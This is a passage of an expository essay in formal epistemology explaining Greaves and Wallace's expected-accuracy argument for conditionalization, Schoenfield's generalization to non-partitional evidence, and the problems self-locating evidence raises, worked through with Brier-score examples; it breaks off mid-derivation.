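# Greaves and Wallace's accuracy argument for conditionalization and self-locating evidence

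## Credences, accuracy scores and self-locating beliefs

Defenders of accuracy-first epistemology hold that accuracy is the fundamental good for a belief to have, and they try to derive the other requirements of rational belief from it. Suppose an agent wants only accuracy from her beliefs, and she knows that she will receive some evidence tomorrow but not what it will be. One question for accuracy-first epistemologists is how she should plan to change her beliefs in response.

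Bayesian epistemologists model beliefs as probabilities, and their standard rule for updating them on new evidence is called conditionalization. In *Justifying conditionalisation*, Greaves and Wallace (2006) proved that, under certain conditions, an agent planning ahead will expect this rule to make her beliefs most accurate. The proof requires a way to score the accuracy of degrees of belief and a set of possible states in which to score them. If those states only describe ways the whole world could be, they leave out beliefs about what time it is or who one is.

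### Credence and conditionalization

A credence is a degree of belief, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how confident an agent is in a proposition. A credence of 1 means the agent is certain that the proposition is true, and a credence of 0 means she is certain that it is false. The epistemologist Joyce writes in *Accuracy and Coherence* that the number corresponds roughly to how far the agent is disposed to presuppose the proposition in her practical and theoretical reasoning.

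Credences, as the term is used here, obey the rules of probability. A logical truth gets 1 and a contradiction gets 0. If two propositions cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true equals the sum of the credences in each. These rules forbid being more confident that George Eliot wrote more than six novels than that she wrote more than five, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011). The argument about updating assumes these rules, which accuracy-first philosophers defend with a separate argument.

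An agent also has conditional credences, which measure how confident she is in one proposition on the supposition that another is true. The credence in A given E is a ratio:

c(A | E) = c(A and E) / c(E), provided that c(E) is greater than 0.

Her credence in A given E is the share of her credence in E that also goes to A. In *Guesswork*, Horowitz (2026) imagines someone who knows that an acquaintance's pet is either a cat or a lizard, and who has credence 0.8 in the cat and 0.2 in the lizard. She also knows that lizards are often green and cats never are. If we take "often" to mean half the time, her credence that the pet is a green lizard is 0.1. Since cats are never green, 0.1 is also her total credence that the pet is green. Her credence in the lizard given that the pet is green is therefore 0.1/0.1, or 1. Given that the pet is not green, her credence in the lizard is 0.1/0.9, or about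 0.11.

All of this describes her at a single moment, before she has learned anything about the pet's colour. Conditionalization connects two moments. It is the rule that on learning E, the new credence in A is the old credence in A given E:

c_new(A) = c_old(A | E).

If she learns that the pet is not green, she therefore lowers her credence in the lizard from 0.2 to about 0.11 and raises her credence in the cat to about 0.89. E in the formula must be everything she learned. Schoenfield (2017), in *Conditionalization Does Not (in General) Maximize Expected Accuracy*, describes this as the strongest proposition one learns, which is often a long conjunction of other propositions.

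An update rule is a plan that assigns a new set of credences for each piece of evidence the agent might receive, and conditionalization is one such rule among many. The pet-guesser could plan to rule out the lizard if she learns that the pet is not green, or she could plan to leave her credence in the lizard at 0.2. Both plans can satisfy the probability rules at any one time, so those rules alone give her no reason to set tomorrow's credences by a ratio of today's. Philosophers had offered several reasons to conditionalize before 2006, but Greaves and Wallace objected that none of them directly addressed the idea that an update rule is rational if and only if one can reasonably expect it to lead to epistemically good outcomes.

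### Scoring a credence

A full belief is accurate if it is true and inaccurate if it is false. A credence of 0.8 in rain is neither true nor false, and Horowitz finds it somewhat mysterious in what sense such a state can get things right. Still, some credences are clearly more accurate than others. If it is raining, credence 0.6 in rain is more accurate than 0.5, and 0.5 is more accurate than 0.4. Joyce generalizes this as truth-directedness, the principle that credences uniformly closer to the truth values are better. The principle rests on his distinction between guessing and estimating, and he takes credences to be estimates. Someone who guesses whether the top card of a shuffled deck is a spade must answer yes or no, and gets no credit for being close. Someone who estimates the truth value of "the top card is a spade", counting truth as 1 and falsehood as 0, does well to answer 1/4.

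Truth-directedness ranks some credences against others but does not determine how much better one is than another. To measure this, epistemologists borrowed scoring rules from economics, where an employer might use one to cut a weather forecaster's pay in proportion to her errors. Joyce uses scoring rules without the incentive. On his view, a third party uses the score to assess how good the credences are, and believers do not pick their credences to earn a good score.

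The best-known rule is the Brier score. For a single proposition in which the agent has credence x, it sets

- inaccuracy = (1 − x)² if the proposition is true,
- inaccuracy = x² if the proposition is false,

and accuracy is the negative of inaccuracy. Credence 0.8 in rain has an inaccuracy of 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it stays dry. The best possible accuracy is 0, and the worst, for being certain of a falsehood, is −1.

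An agent who does not know whether it will rain cannot work out her score. She can work out what score to expect. Let p be her credence in rain, and let x be any credence she might consider having, her own included. By her lights the expected inaccuracy of x is

p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x².

To find the x that does best, differentiate with respect to x:

−2p(1 − x) + 2(1 − p)x = 2(x − p).

The derivative is negative when x is below p, zero when x equals p, and positive when x is above p. Expected inaccuracy therefore has a single minimum, at x = p, so the agent expects her own credence to be less inaccurate than any other. Expected inaccuracy can be rewritten as (x − p)² + p(1 − p), so a credence of x instead of p adds (x − p)². An agent with credence 0.8 expects an inaccuracy of 0.16 from her own credence, 0.17 from a credence of 0.9, and 0.20 from a credence of 1.

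A score is strictly proper when an agent with any probabilistic credences expects them to be more accurate, by that score, than any others. A truth-directed score need not be strictly proper. For example, if we leave out the squaring, inaccuracy is 1 − x for a truth and x for a falsehood, and the score still improves whenever a credence moves closer to the truth. But for an agent with credence 0.8 in rain, the expected inaccuracy of x is 0.8 − 0.6x, which keeps falling until x reaches 1. She expects an inaccuracy of 0.32 from her own credence and 0.20 from being certain of rain.

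For a whole set of credences, the Brier score adds up the squared errors over all the propositions on which the agent has an opinion. The total is still strictly proper, because the score for each proposition is. Write A(c, s) for the accuracy of a set of credences c in a state s. The expected accuracy of c, by the lights of an agent with credences p, is then the average over the states weighted by her credence in each:

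EA_p(c) = Σ p(s) × A(c, s), summed over all states s.

If the score were not strictly proper, an agent could have probabilistically coherent credences and still expect different credences to be at least as accurate. If she cared only about accuracy, she would then be permitted to change her credences without learning anything, and would sometimes have a reason to.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out Joyce's argument that a measure of accuracy must be strictly proper. For any probability function, there is some body of evidence to which that function is the only rational response. Under a score that is not strictly proper, some probability function would give some alternative an expected score at least as good as its own. An agent who held that function could rationally switch to the alternative, so the function would not have been the only rational response to the evidence.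 The argument depends mostly on its first premise, which is plausible for an agent who knows the bias of a coin and nothing else that bears on the toss, but harder to judge for a credence about the causes of a war. Alan Hájek criticized the argument and Richard Pettigrew defended it.

Pérez Carballo, in *Generalized Immodesty Principles in Epistemic Utility Theory*, gives a more modest premise that philosophers commonly use: any probability function can sometimes be rational to hold. Campbell-Moore and Levinstein, in *Strict Propriety is Weak*, think that the main argument establishes only weak propriety, on which an agent never expects other credences to score better than her own but may expect some to score equally well. They then show that weak propriety implies strict propriety if the score for a set of credences is the sum of the scores for its members and every step towards the truth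 improves the score. The Brier score meets both conditions, so its strict propriety follows from weak propriety without a further assumption.

Doubts remain about how much these scores omit or tacitly assume. Ben Levinstein has argued that how much a proposition matters can depend on how things turn out. A stranger's well-being matters a great deal to an agent in the worlds where she meets and falls in love with him, and much less in the worlds where she never does. A score whose weights vary in this way from world to world is no longer strictly proper. This seems to me a point about what is worth being accurate about, and it doesn't affect the plain, unweighted Brier score.

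Horowitz reports another objection, from Patrick Maher and Allan Gibbard, that the value these scores measure goes far beyond accuracy. Her own theory uses no numerical scores and counts credences as accurate to the extent that they license true guesses in forced choices. The two approaches may be closer than they look, because according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gabrielle Kerbel has shown that averaging the quality of an agent's guesses over a large range of forced choices yields a strictly proper score.

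### Propositions about who, where and when

Propositions about rain on a given date, the species of a particular pet or the result of a particular coin toss are eternal, or uncentered. If such a proposition is ever true, it is true at every time and for everyone. Self-locating, or centered, propositions concern who, where or when one is. For example, "It is Monday" is true only on some days, and "I am the pilot" is true of the pilot but not of her passengers.

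Schoenfield (2018), in *An Accuracy Based Approach to Higher Order Evidence*, describes self-locating propositions as those that nobody could learn from an imaginary encyclopedia of the world. The encyclopedia records, in the third person, everything that happens in the past, present and future, and its entries never go out of date. A reader could learn from it that a certain pilot took off at 3:31 on a certain afternoon, but could memorize every entry without finding out what time it is now.

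The philosopher David Lewis had used encyclopedias to make the same point, and in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (1979) he took it further by describing two gods who know every eternal truth about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is. If one of them found out, he would know more than before, yet he would learn nothing new about what the world is like. Lewis concluded that a set of possible worlds cannot always capture what someone believes.

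His remedy was to divide the possibilities more finely. A centered world is a possible world with a person and a time marked in it. Lewis credited the idea to W. V. Quine, who had marked a point in space and time to describe what a cat wants when it wants to be on a roof. A self-locating proposition is a set of centered worlds. For example, "It is Monday" is the set of all centered worlds whose marked time falls on a Monday. Eternal propositions also fit this scheme, because for any possible world, each one includes either all of that world's centered worlds or none of them.

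A small case shows how the pieces go together. Suppose an agent knows that a coin has landed heads or tails, and that today is Monday or Tuesday. There are two possible worlds, heads and tails, with two possible days in each, which gives four centered worlds:

| | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | heads, and it is Monday | heads, and it is Tuesday |
| Tails | tails, and it is Monday | tails, and it is Tuesday |

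The eternal proposition "the coin landed heads" is the top row, and the self-locating proposition "it is Monday" is the left-hand column, which contains one cell from each world. One set of credences can cover all four cells, and the ratio formula for conditional credence applies to them unchanged. The puzzle of Sleeping Beauty, who wakes without knowing what day it is, uses a space much like this one.

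Accuracy scores also carry over to self-locating beliefs, provided that they are evaluated at centered worlds. Lewis has another example, an insomniac who lies awake for hours wondering what time it is. Suppose his credence that it is past three o'clock stays at 0.7 throughout. Its inaccuracy is 0.49 at two o'clock and 0.09 at four o'clock. His credence and the possible world he inhabits are the same at both times, so a score that depended only on those two things would be the same too.

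There are alternatives to centered worlds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) contrasts Lewis's theory with John Perry's, in which people believe ordinary propositions and self-locating beliefs are distinguished by the mental state through which people believe them. Other philosophers think the famous examples only illustrate an older puzzle about how one can know the same thing under two names. Still, most people who have proposed update rules for self-locating beliefs build their formal models on Lewis's scheme.

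Lewis expected the switch to centered worlds to change "very little" in decision theory, though he later qualified this remark in a footnote. He was right about an agent at a single moment, as the coin and the insomniac suggest. But an agent who learns also moves through time. Perry gives an example of this too, in which a professor sits in his office knowing that a meeting starts at noon, and gets up only when he comes to believe that it starts now.

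A theory of learning usually describes an agent who becomes more accurate about an unchanging fact, such as the atomic number of lead, as she gathers evidence. But the professor's belief that it is not yet noon is true at half past eleven and false an hour later, so a credence that was perfectly accurate when he formed it can become perfectly inaccurate without his making a mistake.

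## How Greaves and Wallace show that conditionalization maximizes expected accuracy

Greaves and Wallace's theorem is easiest to follow for evidence whose truth does not change with time, such as the result of a medical test. Suppose a doctor has credence 0.5 in H, the proposition that her patient has a certain infection. She has ordered a test that is right 80% of the time, whether or not he is infected, and she will see the result tomorrow. How should she plan to change her credence in H?

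### States, evidence and available rules

A state settles everything on which the agent has an opinion. The doctor has four states: the patient is infected and the test is positive (credence 0.4), infected and negative (0.1), healthy and positive (0.1), or healthy and negative (0.4). Tomorrow she will learn either that the test is positive or that it is negative. These two propositions form an evidence partition, since exactly one of them is true in each state. Each proposition is called a cell, and here each cell contains two states.

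An update rule assigns a set of credences to each cell, so it gives the same credences in any two states where the agent's evidence is the same. Greaves and Wallace call such rules available. Without this restriction the theorem would be useless, because the best plan would always be to believe all and only the truths, a plan Schoenfield calls the truth rule. To follow it, the doctor would have to be certain of H if the patient is infected and tests positive, and certain that H is false if he is healthy and tests positive, even though she would see the same test result in both cases.

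To find the expected accuracy of a rule U, take the credences that the agent would adopt in each state, score them in that state, and average the scores using her earlier credences p as weights:

EA_p(U) = Σ p(s) × A(U(E_s), s), summed over all states s,

where E_s is the cell that contains s.

### The proof

Pettigrew (2012), in *Bayesian epistemology III*, gives a compact version of the proof. It begins by grouping the states by cell. Each state belongs to exactly one cell, so the grouping leaves nothing out and counts nothing twice:

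EA_p(U) = Σ_i Σ_(s in E_i) p(s) × A(U(E_i), s).

For any state s in the cell E_i, the definition of conditional credence gives p(s) = p(E_i) × p(s | E_i), provided that p(E_i) is greater than 0. The factor p(E_i) is the same for every state in the cell, so it can come out of the inner sum:

EA_p(U) = Σ_i p(E_i) × [ Σ_(s in E_i) p(s | E_i) × A(U(E_i), s) ].

The expression in square brackets is the expected accuracy of the credences U(E_i), as judged by an agent whose credences are p(· | E_i), the old credences conditional on E_i. This agent gives no credence to states outside the cell, so it makes no difference that the inner sum omits them. Her credences are also a probability function, so by strict propriety she expects them to be more accurate than any others. The expression therefore reaches its maximum exactly when U(E_i) = p(· | E_i).

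The agent can choose her response to each cell separately, and her choice for one cell does not affect the bracket for another. She therefore maximizes the sum by maximizing each bracket, which means planning to conditionalize on whichever cell she learns.

Uniqueness follows from strict propriety. If a rule departs from conditionalization in some cell with positive credence, the bracket for that cell falls short of its maximum, and no other bracket can make up the loss. A cell with credence 0 adds nothing to the sum, whatever the agent plans for it. Nielsen (2021), in *Accuracy-Dominance and Conditionalization*, points out that such a plan can be odd. If the agent gives a piece of evidence credence 0, she could plan to respond to it by becoming certain of a state it rules out, and her expected accuracy would not suffer.

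Most of this proof is older than accuracy-first epistemology. In 1976 Peter M. Brown used the same steps to show that an agent who will make a practical decision after learning something should expect to decide best if she conditionalizes. His version scores credences by the utility of the action they lead to. In any one decision, though, other rules can tie with conditionalization, because different credences often lead to the same action. For example, the doctor might prescribe the same drug at credence 0.8 as at 0.95. A strictly proper accuracy score distinguishes the two credences even when no decision depends on them.

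### The theorem in numbers

To keep the arithmetic short, we score only the doctor's credence in H, using the Brier score. Her credence in H given a positive result is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, and given a negative result it is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. She could plan to adopt those credences, to ignore the test and stay at 0.5, or to overreact by moving to 0.95 after a positive result and 0.05 after a negative one.

| Plan | Inaccuracy if the test is right (credence 0.8) | Inaccuracy if the test is wrong (credence 0.2) | Expected inaccuracy |
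|---|---|---|---|
| Conditionalize: 0.8 or 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Stay at 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Overreact: 0.95 or 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.1825 |

Conditionalizing has the lowest expected inaccuracy, as the theorem implies. But overreacting gives the more accurate credence whenever the test is right, which the doctor thinks is 80% likely. Its expected inaccuracy is higher only because its errors are so large when the test is wrong. So the argument depends on ranking plans by their expected inaccuracy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Catrin Campbell-Moore and Bernhard Salow have studied agents who follow Lara Buchak's decision theory, which lets them give extra weight to bad or good outcomes. With a score suited to such agents, the same kind of argument leads them to plan on a different update rule.

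The argument for conditionalization also depends on strict propriety, but Greaves and Wallace's main result, as Schoenfield explains, does not assume it and supports a rule they call quasi-conditionalization. An agent who follows this rule works out her conditional credences and then adopts whatever credences someone with those conditional credences would expect to be most accurate. Greaves and Wallace state as a corollary that if the score is strictly proper, the second step changes nothing and the rule is ordinary conditionalization.

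Suppose instead that the doctor uses the unsquared score, under which anyone with a credence of 0.8 expects to do better by being certain. After a positive result, a quasi-conditionalizer would become certain that the patient is infected, even though she knows the test is wrong one time in five. Few people would consider this rational, and a defender of conditionalization needs the arguments for strict propriety to rule it out.

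### When the possible evidence is not a partition

An agent who follows U adopts the credences U(E) when she *learns* E, but the grouped sum in the proof scores those credences in every state where E is *true*. For the doctor this makes no difference, because she will learn "positive" in exactly the states where the test is positive. Schoenfield showed that in general the sum gives the expected accuracy of following a rule only if the propositions the agent might learn form a partition and she is certain that whatever she learns will be true (factivity). Greaves and Wallace state the first condition but leave the second implicit.

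Schoenfield proved that both conditions hold exactly when the agent is certain, of each E she might learn, that E is true if and only if she learns it. Suppose both conditions hold. If she learns E, then E is true by factivity. If E is true, then it is the only true proposition in the partition, and she will learn a true proposition from the partition, so she will learn E. Conversely, suppose she is certain that each E is true if and only if she learns it. Factivity follows at once. The possible E's also form a partition, because each stands for everything she might learn. She must learn exactly one such body of evidence, even if it is empty, so exactly one E is true.

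Some learning involves an evidence partition. Pettigrew (2019), in *What is conditionalization, and why should we do it?*, gives the examples of stepping on digital scales, asking an expert a yes-or-no question and counting the spots on a ladybird. He reports that David Lewis thought all learning involves such a partition.

Suppose instead that someone rolls a fair die out of your sight. You know that she will say "odd" if the number is odd, "six" if it is a six, and "even" if it is a two or a four. Whatever she says will be true, so factivity holds. But if the die lands six, both "six" and "even" are true, so the three propositions are not a partition.

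Suppose you hear "even". Conditionalizing on the proposition that the number is even gives two, four and six a credence of 1/3 each. But you knew that she would have told you if the number were six. If you conditionalize on having learned "even", six gets 0, and two and four get 1/2 each.

The accuracy scores support the second answer. Inaccuracy here is the sum of the squared errors in your credences about the six faces. When you hear "even", the number is two or four. In either case, credences of 1/3 each in two, four and six have an inaccuracy of 2/3, while credences of 1/2 each in two and four and 0 in six have an inaccuracy of 1/2. The two rules give the same credences when you hear "odd" or "six". Over the six possible rolls, expected inaccuracy is 5/9 for conditionalizing on what you learned and 1/2 for conditionalizing on having learned it.

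The original proof goes wrong here because, if we group the states by which announcement would be true, the six appears twice, under "six" and under "even". Conditionalization still maximizes the resulting sum. But the sum includes a score for your response to "even" in a state where you would never make that response, so it is no longer the expected accuracy of anything you might do.

### Schoenfield's general theorem

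A defender of conditionalization can reply that we have misdescribed the evidence. You learned that the speaker *said* "even", and the propositions about what she said do form a partition. Conditionalizing on that gives the six a credence of 0, as it should.

This works for the die, but Schoenfield doubts that it works everywhere. She imagines turning on the radio and learning that it is raining in Singapore. It could have been raining there without her learning it, so the defender says she really learned that the radio *reported* rain. But the station might broadcast the report while her set picks up only static. Perhaps, then, she learned that she had an experience as of hearing the report. But people miss details of their experiences, such as a slight emphasis on the word "raining", and she could have learned about such a detail too. This defense saves the partition only if every rational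 agent is certain in advance that she will learn only about her own experience and will miss no learnable fact about it. Small children seem to learn about the world before they have the concepts to describe their experiences, so the first certainty is hard to justify. Nielsen, who assumes an evidence partition for his own theorems, admits that the assumption is "not really philosophically defensible".

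Schoenfield's own solution is to change the cells. Let L(E) be the proposition that E is the whole of what the agent learns. Whatever the possible pieces of evidence are like, the propositions L(E) always form a partition, because she will learn exactly one whole body of evidence. And she adopts U(E) in exactly the states where L(E) is true. So we can group the states by L(E), take out the factor p(L(E)), and apply strict propriety inside each cell just as before. The bracket now reaches its maximum when

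U(E) = p(· | L(E)).

For any learning experience that an agent can describe in advance by a list of propositions, the rule with the highest expected accuracy is therefore to conditionalize on L(E), the proposition that the agent has learned E. When the evidence is a partition and factivity holds, the agent is certain that E is true if and only if L(E) is, so conditionalizing on E gives the same credences as conditionalizing on L(E). The dispute over the radio thus does not affect the general theorem. Even if the defender is right that a rational agent always has an evidence partition, conditionalizing on L(E) is still the best rule, and ordinary conditionalization is equivalent to it.

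The rules also differ when factivity fails. Some philosophers think that a person's evidence can include falsehoods. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 10% chance that E is false if it becomes her evidence. Conditionalizing on E would make her certain of E. Conditionalizing on having learned E would make her certain that she learned E but leave her with credence 0.9 in E itself.

That last certainty worries some philosophers, because Schoenfield's rule requires anyone who learns something to be certain that she learned it, and people do not always know what they have learned. Aaron Bronfman considered a similar rule and rejected it because some agents cannot competently carry it out. He would compare only rules that an agent can execute. Schoenfield answers that Greaves and Wallace were asking how an ideal processor of information would update. Such an agent already becomes certain of everything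 her evidence entails, however remote, and conditionalizing on having learned a proposition is just another operation on it. It also seems wrong to let a person's view of her own limits excuse her. Someone who expects to stay certain that her child is the best player on the team, whatever she sees, should not be required to stay certain if she can in fact judge the matter fairly.

Schultheis (2025), in *Accurate Updating*, thinks that this reply misses part of the problem. She distinguishes between following a rule and adopting it, that is, planning to follow it. In an example she takes from Timothy Williamson, you glimpse a distant clock with no markings. If the hand points to 4:05, your evidence is that it points between 4:04 and 4:06, and if it points to 4:06, your evidence is that it points between 4:05 and 4:07. You might mistake one for the other. If you conditionalize on having learned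 the first, you become certain that the hand points to exactly 4:05, since no other position would have given you that evidence. But if you try to do this and mistake your evidence, you become certain of the wrong position.

The general theorem concerns the accuracy of *following* a rule, so it does not settle which rule an agent should adopt if she might fail to follow it. Schultheis scores the credences that the agent would actually end up with after adopting a rule. Schultheis proves that, even when error is possible, an agent who is confident enough that she would succeed in conditionalizing on having learned should expect adopting a variant of that rule to be more accurate than adopting ordinary conditionalization.

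### From a good plan to a good update

The theorem ranks plans using the agent's earlier credences, which may be badly wrong. If the doctor's test is no better than a coin toss, conditionalizing on its results will give her an average inaccuracy of 0.34 over many patients, compared with 0.25 if she had stayed at 0.5. Given what she believed about the test, she was still right to expect conditionalizing to be more accurate.

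The proof also uses the same weights p(s) for every plan. That is reasonable if the doctor's plan for responding to the test doesn't affect whether the patient is infected. But suppose H were the proposition that the doctor will sleep well tonight, and that being confident of it would help her sleep. The probability of H would then vary with the plan, and the comparison of credences inside each cell would no longer hold the circumstances fixed.

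The argument also assumes that a plan specifies a single response to each piece of evidence. Pettigrew imagines a meteorologist who will soon hear whether a hurricane has hit Florida. If she hears that it has, conditionalizing would give her credence 0.75 that it struck Panama City and 0.25 that it struck Pensacola. She might instead have a plan that permits either 0.7 and 0.3 or 0.8 and 0.2. If we score such a plan by the average accuracy of the responses it permits, she should expect conditionalizing to do better. But we could also treat her choice of response as a further fact about the world that might be correlated with where the hurricane struck. Pettigrew shows that on this second approach the argument cannot rule out every plan of this sort.

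Finally, a reason to make a plan is not by itself a reason to carry it out. Suppose the doctor plans to conditionalize, sees a positive result and ends up with credence 0.95 in H instead of the planned 0.8. If accuracy is measured by a strictly proper score, she now expects 0.95 to be more accurate than 0.8, so her present expectations give her no reason to switch to 0.8. Pettigrew lists three assumptions in the usual argument from planning to updating: that there is always an evidence partition, that a rational agent must make a plan, and that she must then stick to it. Philosophers have denied each of these, and Pettigrew himself has denied the last.

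Hannes Leitgeb and Pettigrew argue for conditionalization without using plans. On their view, an agent who has just learned E should adopt the credences with the highest expected accuracy, using her old credences to calculate the expectation over only the states in which E is true. By strict propriety, those are her old credences conditional on E. The argument applies directly to the doctor who already has the positive result, but only if she should still use yesterday's credences to evaluate her options.

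## How to update when the evidence says what time it is

Suppose a traveler gets off a ferry that was due on Sunday. She has lost count of the nights, and has credence 0.9 that the ferry was on time and today is Sunday, and credence 0.1 that it was a day late and today is Monday. The next morning, she reads in that day's newspaper that it is Monday. What should she now believe about the ferry?

When she reads "Monday" in the newspaper the morning after she landed, she should conclude that the ferry was on time, because if it had been late, today would be Tuesday. Conditionalization gives the opposite answer. Yesterday she thought that it could be Monday only if the ferry was late, so her credence that the ferry was late, given "today is Monday", was 0.1/0.1, or 1. If she now conditionalizes on "today is Monday", her credence that the ferry was on time drops from 0.9 to 0. Since the ferry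 was on time, that credence has a Brier inaccuracy of 1, the worst possible. On the day she landed, she was 90% confident that she would read "Monday" the next morning, so the expected inaccuracy of conditionalizing was at least 0.9. The expected inaccuracy of ignoring the newspaper and staying at 0.9 was 0.09.

Philosophers usually introduce the problem with an agent who is certain of the time. Schoenfield imagines sitting in a waiting room, certain that it is 2:30, and then seeing the clock change to 2:31. Conditionalization never lowers a credence of 1, a feature that Meacham (2010), in *Unravelling the Tangled Web*, describes as making certainties permanent. So she would end up certain that it is both 2:30 and 2:31. (Strictly, the ratio formula gives no answer here, because her old credence in "it is 2:31" was 0.)

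Conditionalization works by narrowing the possibilities down to the one that is true, but the truth about what time it is keeps changing. Darren Bradley therefore denies, in *Self-Locating Belief and Updating on Learning*, that certainty about the time is the core of the problem. The ferry case supports him and shows that avoiding such certainty is not enough. The traveler was never certain what day it was, and conditionalizing still makes her certain of a falsehood.

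### True when?

The traveler does not satisfy the conditions of Greaves and Wallace's theorem, though she seems to, because tomorrow's newspaper will have one date on it and she is certain that the date will be correct. Schoenfield points out that factivity, the certainty that whatever one learns will be true, is underspecified for self-locating evidence because it leaves open when the evidence must be true. The theorem requires the agent to be certain that if she learns P later, P is true now, while she is comparing update rules. The traveler is not certain of this, because she thinks she will probably learn "today is Monday" tomorrow and that it is probably false today.

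The requirement arises because the proof groups states by which piece of evidence is true when the agent makes her plan. If the ferry was late, today is Monday, so the proof puts that state under "Monday", even though the traveler will read "Tuesday" in it. If the ferry was on time, today is Sunday, so the state belongs under neither "Monday" nor "Tuesday", the two dates she might read.

In Schoenfield's example, you might think on a Sunday that if Taylor's Café is open today, it is probably open on national holidays too. But if you learn on Monday that the café is "open today", you learn only that it opens on Mondays, which is no evidence about holidays.

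Self-locating evidence does not always cause this trouble. In Fairies and Demons, a case Schoenfield adapts from one of Bradley's, Sleeping Beauty will wake up on ten successive days. Each day she will meet either a fairy or a demon and then lose all memory of having been awake. If she is blessed, she will meet a fairy on nine days and a demon on one. If she is cursed, the numbers are reversed. She knows all this and has credence 0.5 that she is blessed. One morning she wakes and then sees a fairy.

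On waking, she should have credence 0.9 that she will see a fairy today if she is blessed, and 0.1 if she is cursed. By conditionalization, her credence that she is blessed, once she sees the fairy, is

(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9.

Schoenfield and Bradley both accept this answer, which depends on a self-locating proposition, "I see a fairy today". Beauty was already certain that she would see a fairy on at least one of the ten days, so this eternal proposition gives her no reason to change her mind. Conditionalizing is safe here because time-indexed factivity holds. "Today" refers to the same day just before she sees the fairy and just after, so if she is about to learn that there is a fairy today, it is already true that there is a fairy today.

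In *Self-location is no problem for conditionalization* (2011), Bradley had proposed a different test for when to conditionalize, based on how an agent acquires a belief about time. In discovery, she finds out the truth about something she was unsure of, as Beauty does when she sees the fairy. She may also change a belief because its truth value has changed, as when she watches the clock reach 2:31, which Bradley calls mutation. On his view, we should conditionalize on discoveries, and mutation should not affect our eternal beliefs.

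Schoenfield objects that some discoveries violate time-indexed factivity. A pilot might wonder on Sunday whether a lack of oxygen will impair her reasoning during Monday's flight, and then discover on Monday that "my reasoning is impaired now". She has discovered something that was false on Sunday. Bradley replies that this is not a discovery in his sense, which requires the agent to be certain that the truth value of the evidence does not change over the period. If his definition does require this, the pilot is not a counterexample, and it is hard to find a case in which the two tests disagree.

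The traveler cannot use either test to decide how to update. The newspaper's date is not a discovery in Bradley's strict sense, because the truth value of "today is Monday" changed overnight. Nor did she merely keep track of time, because she was not certain which date she would read. If she followed the advice for mutation and left her eternal beliefs unchanged, her credence that the ferry was on time would stay at 0.9, when she ought to be certain of it.

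We could divide her update into two steps. Overnight, she moves her beliefs about the day forward without changing her mind about the ferry, so she has credence 0.9 that it is Monday and 0.1 that it is Tuesday. Then she reads the newspaper and conditionalizes, which gives the right answer. But conditionalization doesn't cover the overnight step.

### Conditionalizing on having learned the date

Schoenfield's general rule is to conditionalize on the proposition that one learned E, and she recommends it for self-locating evidence too. The traveler would conditionalize on the proposition that she reads "Monday" on the morning after she lands. When she landed, she was certain that this would happen if and only if the ferry was on time. So her new credence that it was on time is 1, as it should be.

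But her credence about the day is wrong. When she landed, she was certain that if she was going to read "Monday" the next morning, then it was Sunday. Conditionalizing on having learned "Monday" therefore leaves her certain, as she reads Monday's newspaper, that today is Sunday. Topey (2022), in *Higher-Order Evidence and the Dynamics of Self-Location*, notices the same result for Schoenfield's pilot, who would fly her plane on Monday morning certain that it was still Sunday night.

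Bradley poses a related objection as a dilemma about whether "I learned E" is self-locating or eternal. Suppose it is self-locating, and means something like "today I learned that it is Monday". An agent who was certain that it was Sunday can then infer that today is Monday, but nothing has removed her belief that today is Sunday, so she again believes both.

Suppose instead that it is eternal and means that the agent learns E at some time. That avoids the contradiction but gives the wrong answer in Fairies and Demons. Beauty always knew that she would learn at some time that she was seeing a fairy, so her credence that she is blessed would stay at 0.5.

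A referee suggested to Bradley that Beauty could name the present day *t* and conditionalize on the eternal proposition that she sees a fairy at *t*. Bradley answers that conditionalization needs a single proposition that she was unsure of earlier and learned later. If *t* means "this day", on Sunday it refers to Sunday, and seeing a fairy on Sunday has no bearing on whether she is blessed. If *t* means "whatever day I see a fairy", she learns nothing new.

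Schoenfield's own discussion contains a better reply. She treats "I learned E" differently in different cases. For the pilot, who plans on Sunday how to respond on Monday, she takes it to be eternal. For Beauty, she compares update rules using the credences Beauty has on waking. At that point Beauty is certain that she will learn "there is a fairy today" in a moment if and only if there is a fairy today. The learned proposition can be self-locating here without contradiction, because nothing Beauty believes about the day becomes false between waking and seeing the fairy.

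Bradley accepts that this update is correct. But, as he says in a footnote, we "still need a theory" of how beliefs should change from one day to the next. Schoenfield's reply starts from Beauty's credences when she wakes up, and it doesn't explain how she got them from her Sunday credences. The traveler's overnight step raises the same question.

### Scoring tomorrow's credences tomorrow

A rule that has been proved to maximize expected accuracy can still make someone certain of the wrong day. Topey traces the problem to the definition of expected accuracy. In Schoenfield's sum, as in Greaves and Wallace's, the score for the agent's new credences in a state s depends on what is true in s. When states are centered worlds, the time marked in s is the time at which she makes the plan. If the ferry was on time, that time is Sunday. So the sum gives the traveler a perfect score for being certain,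 on Monday, that it is Sunday.

The original formula does even worse for an agent who always knows what time it is. Any evidence she might receive tomorrow includes the information that tomorrow has arrived, and she now has credence 0 in every state where that is true. Topey points out that the formula would therefore give every update rule an expected accuracy of 0.

The remedy is to score the new credences in the state that obtains once the agent has them. Schwarz (2025), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*, gives a short derivation of the rule that results. Call the state in which the agent's next update takes place the successor of her present state. It is the same possible world with the same person marked in it, but at a later time. Write s′ for the successor of s. The expected accuracy of an update rule U is then

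EA_p(U) = Σ p(s) × A(U(E_s′), s′), summed over all present states s,

where E_s′ is the evidence she receives in s′. The weights are still her present credences, since those are all she has to plan with, but both the evidence and the accuracy score now belong to the later state.

Next, move each state's credence to its successor. Define a new set of credences p⁺ by

p⁺(s′) = p(s),

with 0 for any state that is not a successor. Substituting this into the sum gives

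EA_p(U) = Σ p⁺(s′) × A(U(E_s′), s′), summed over all successors s′.

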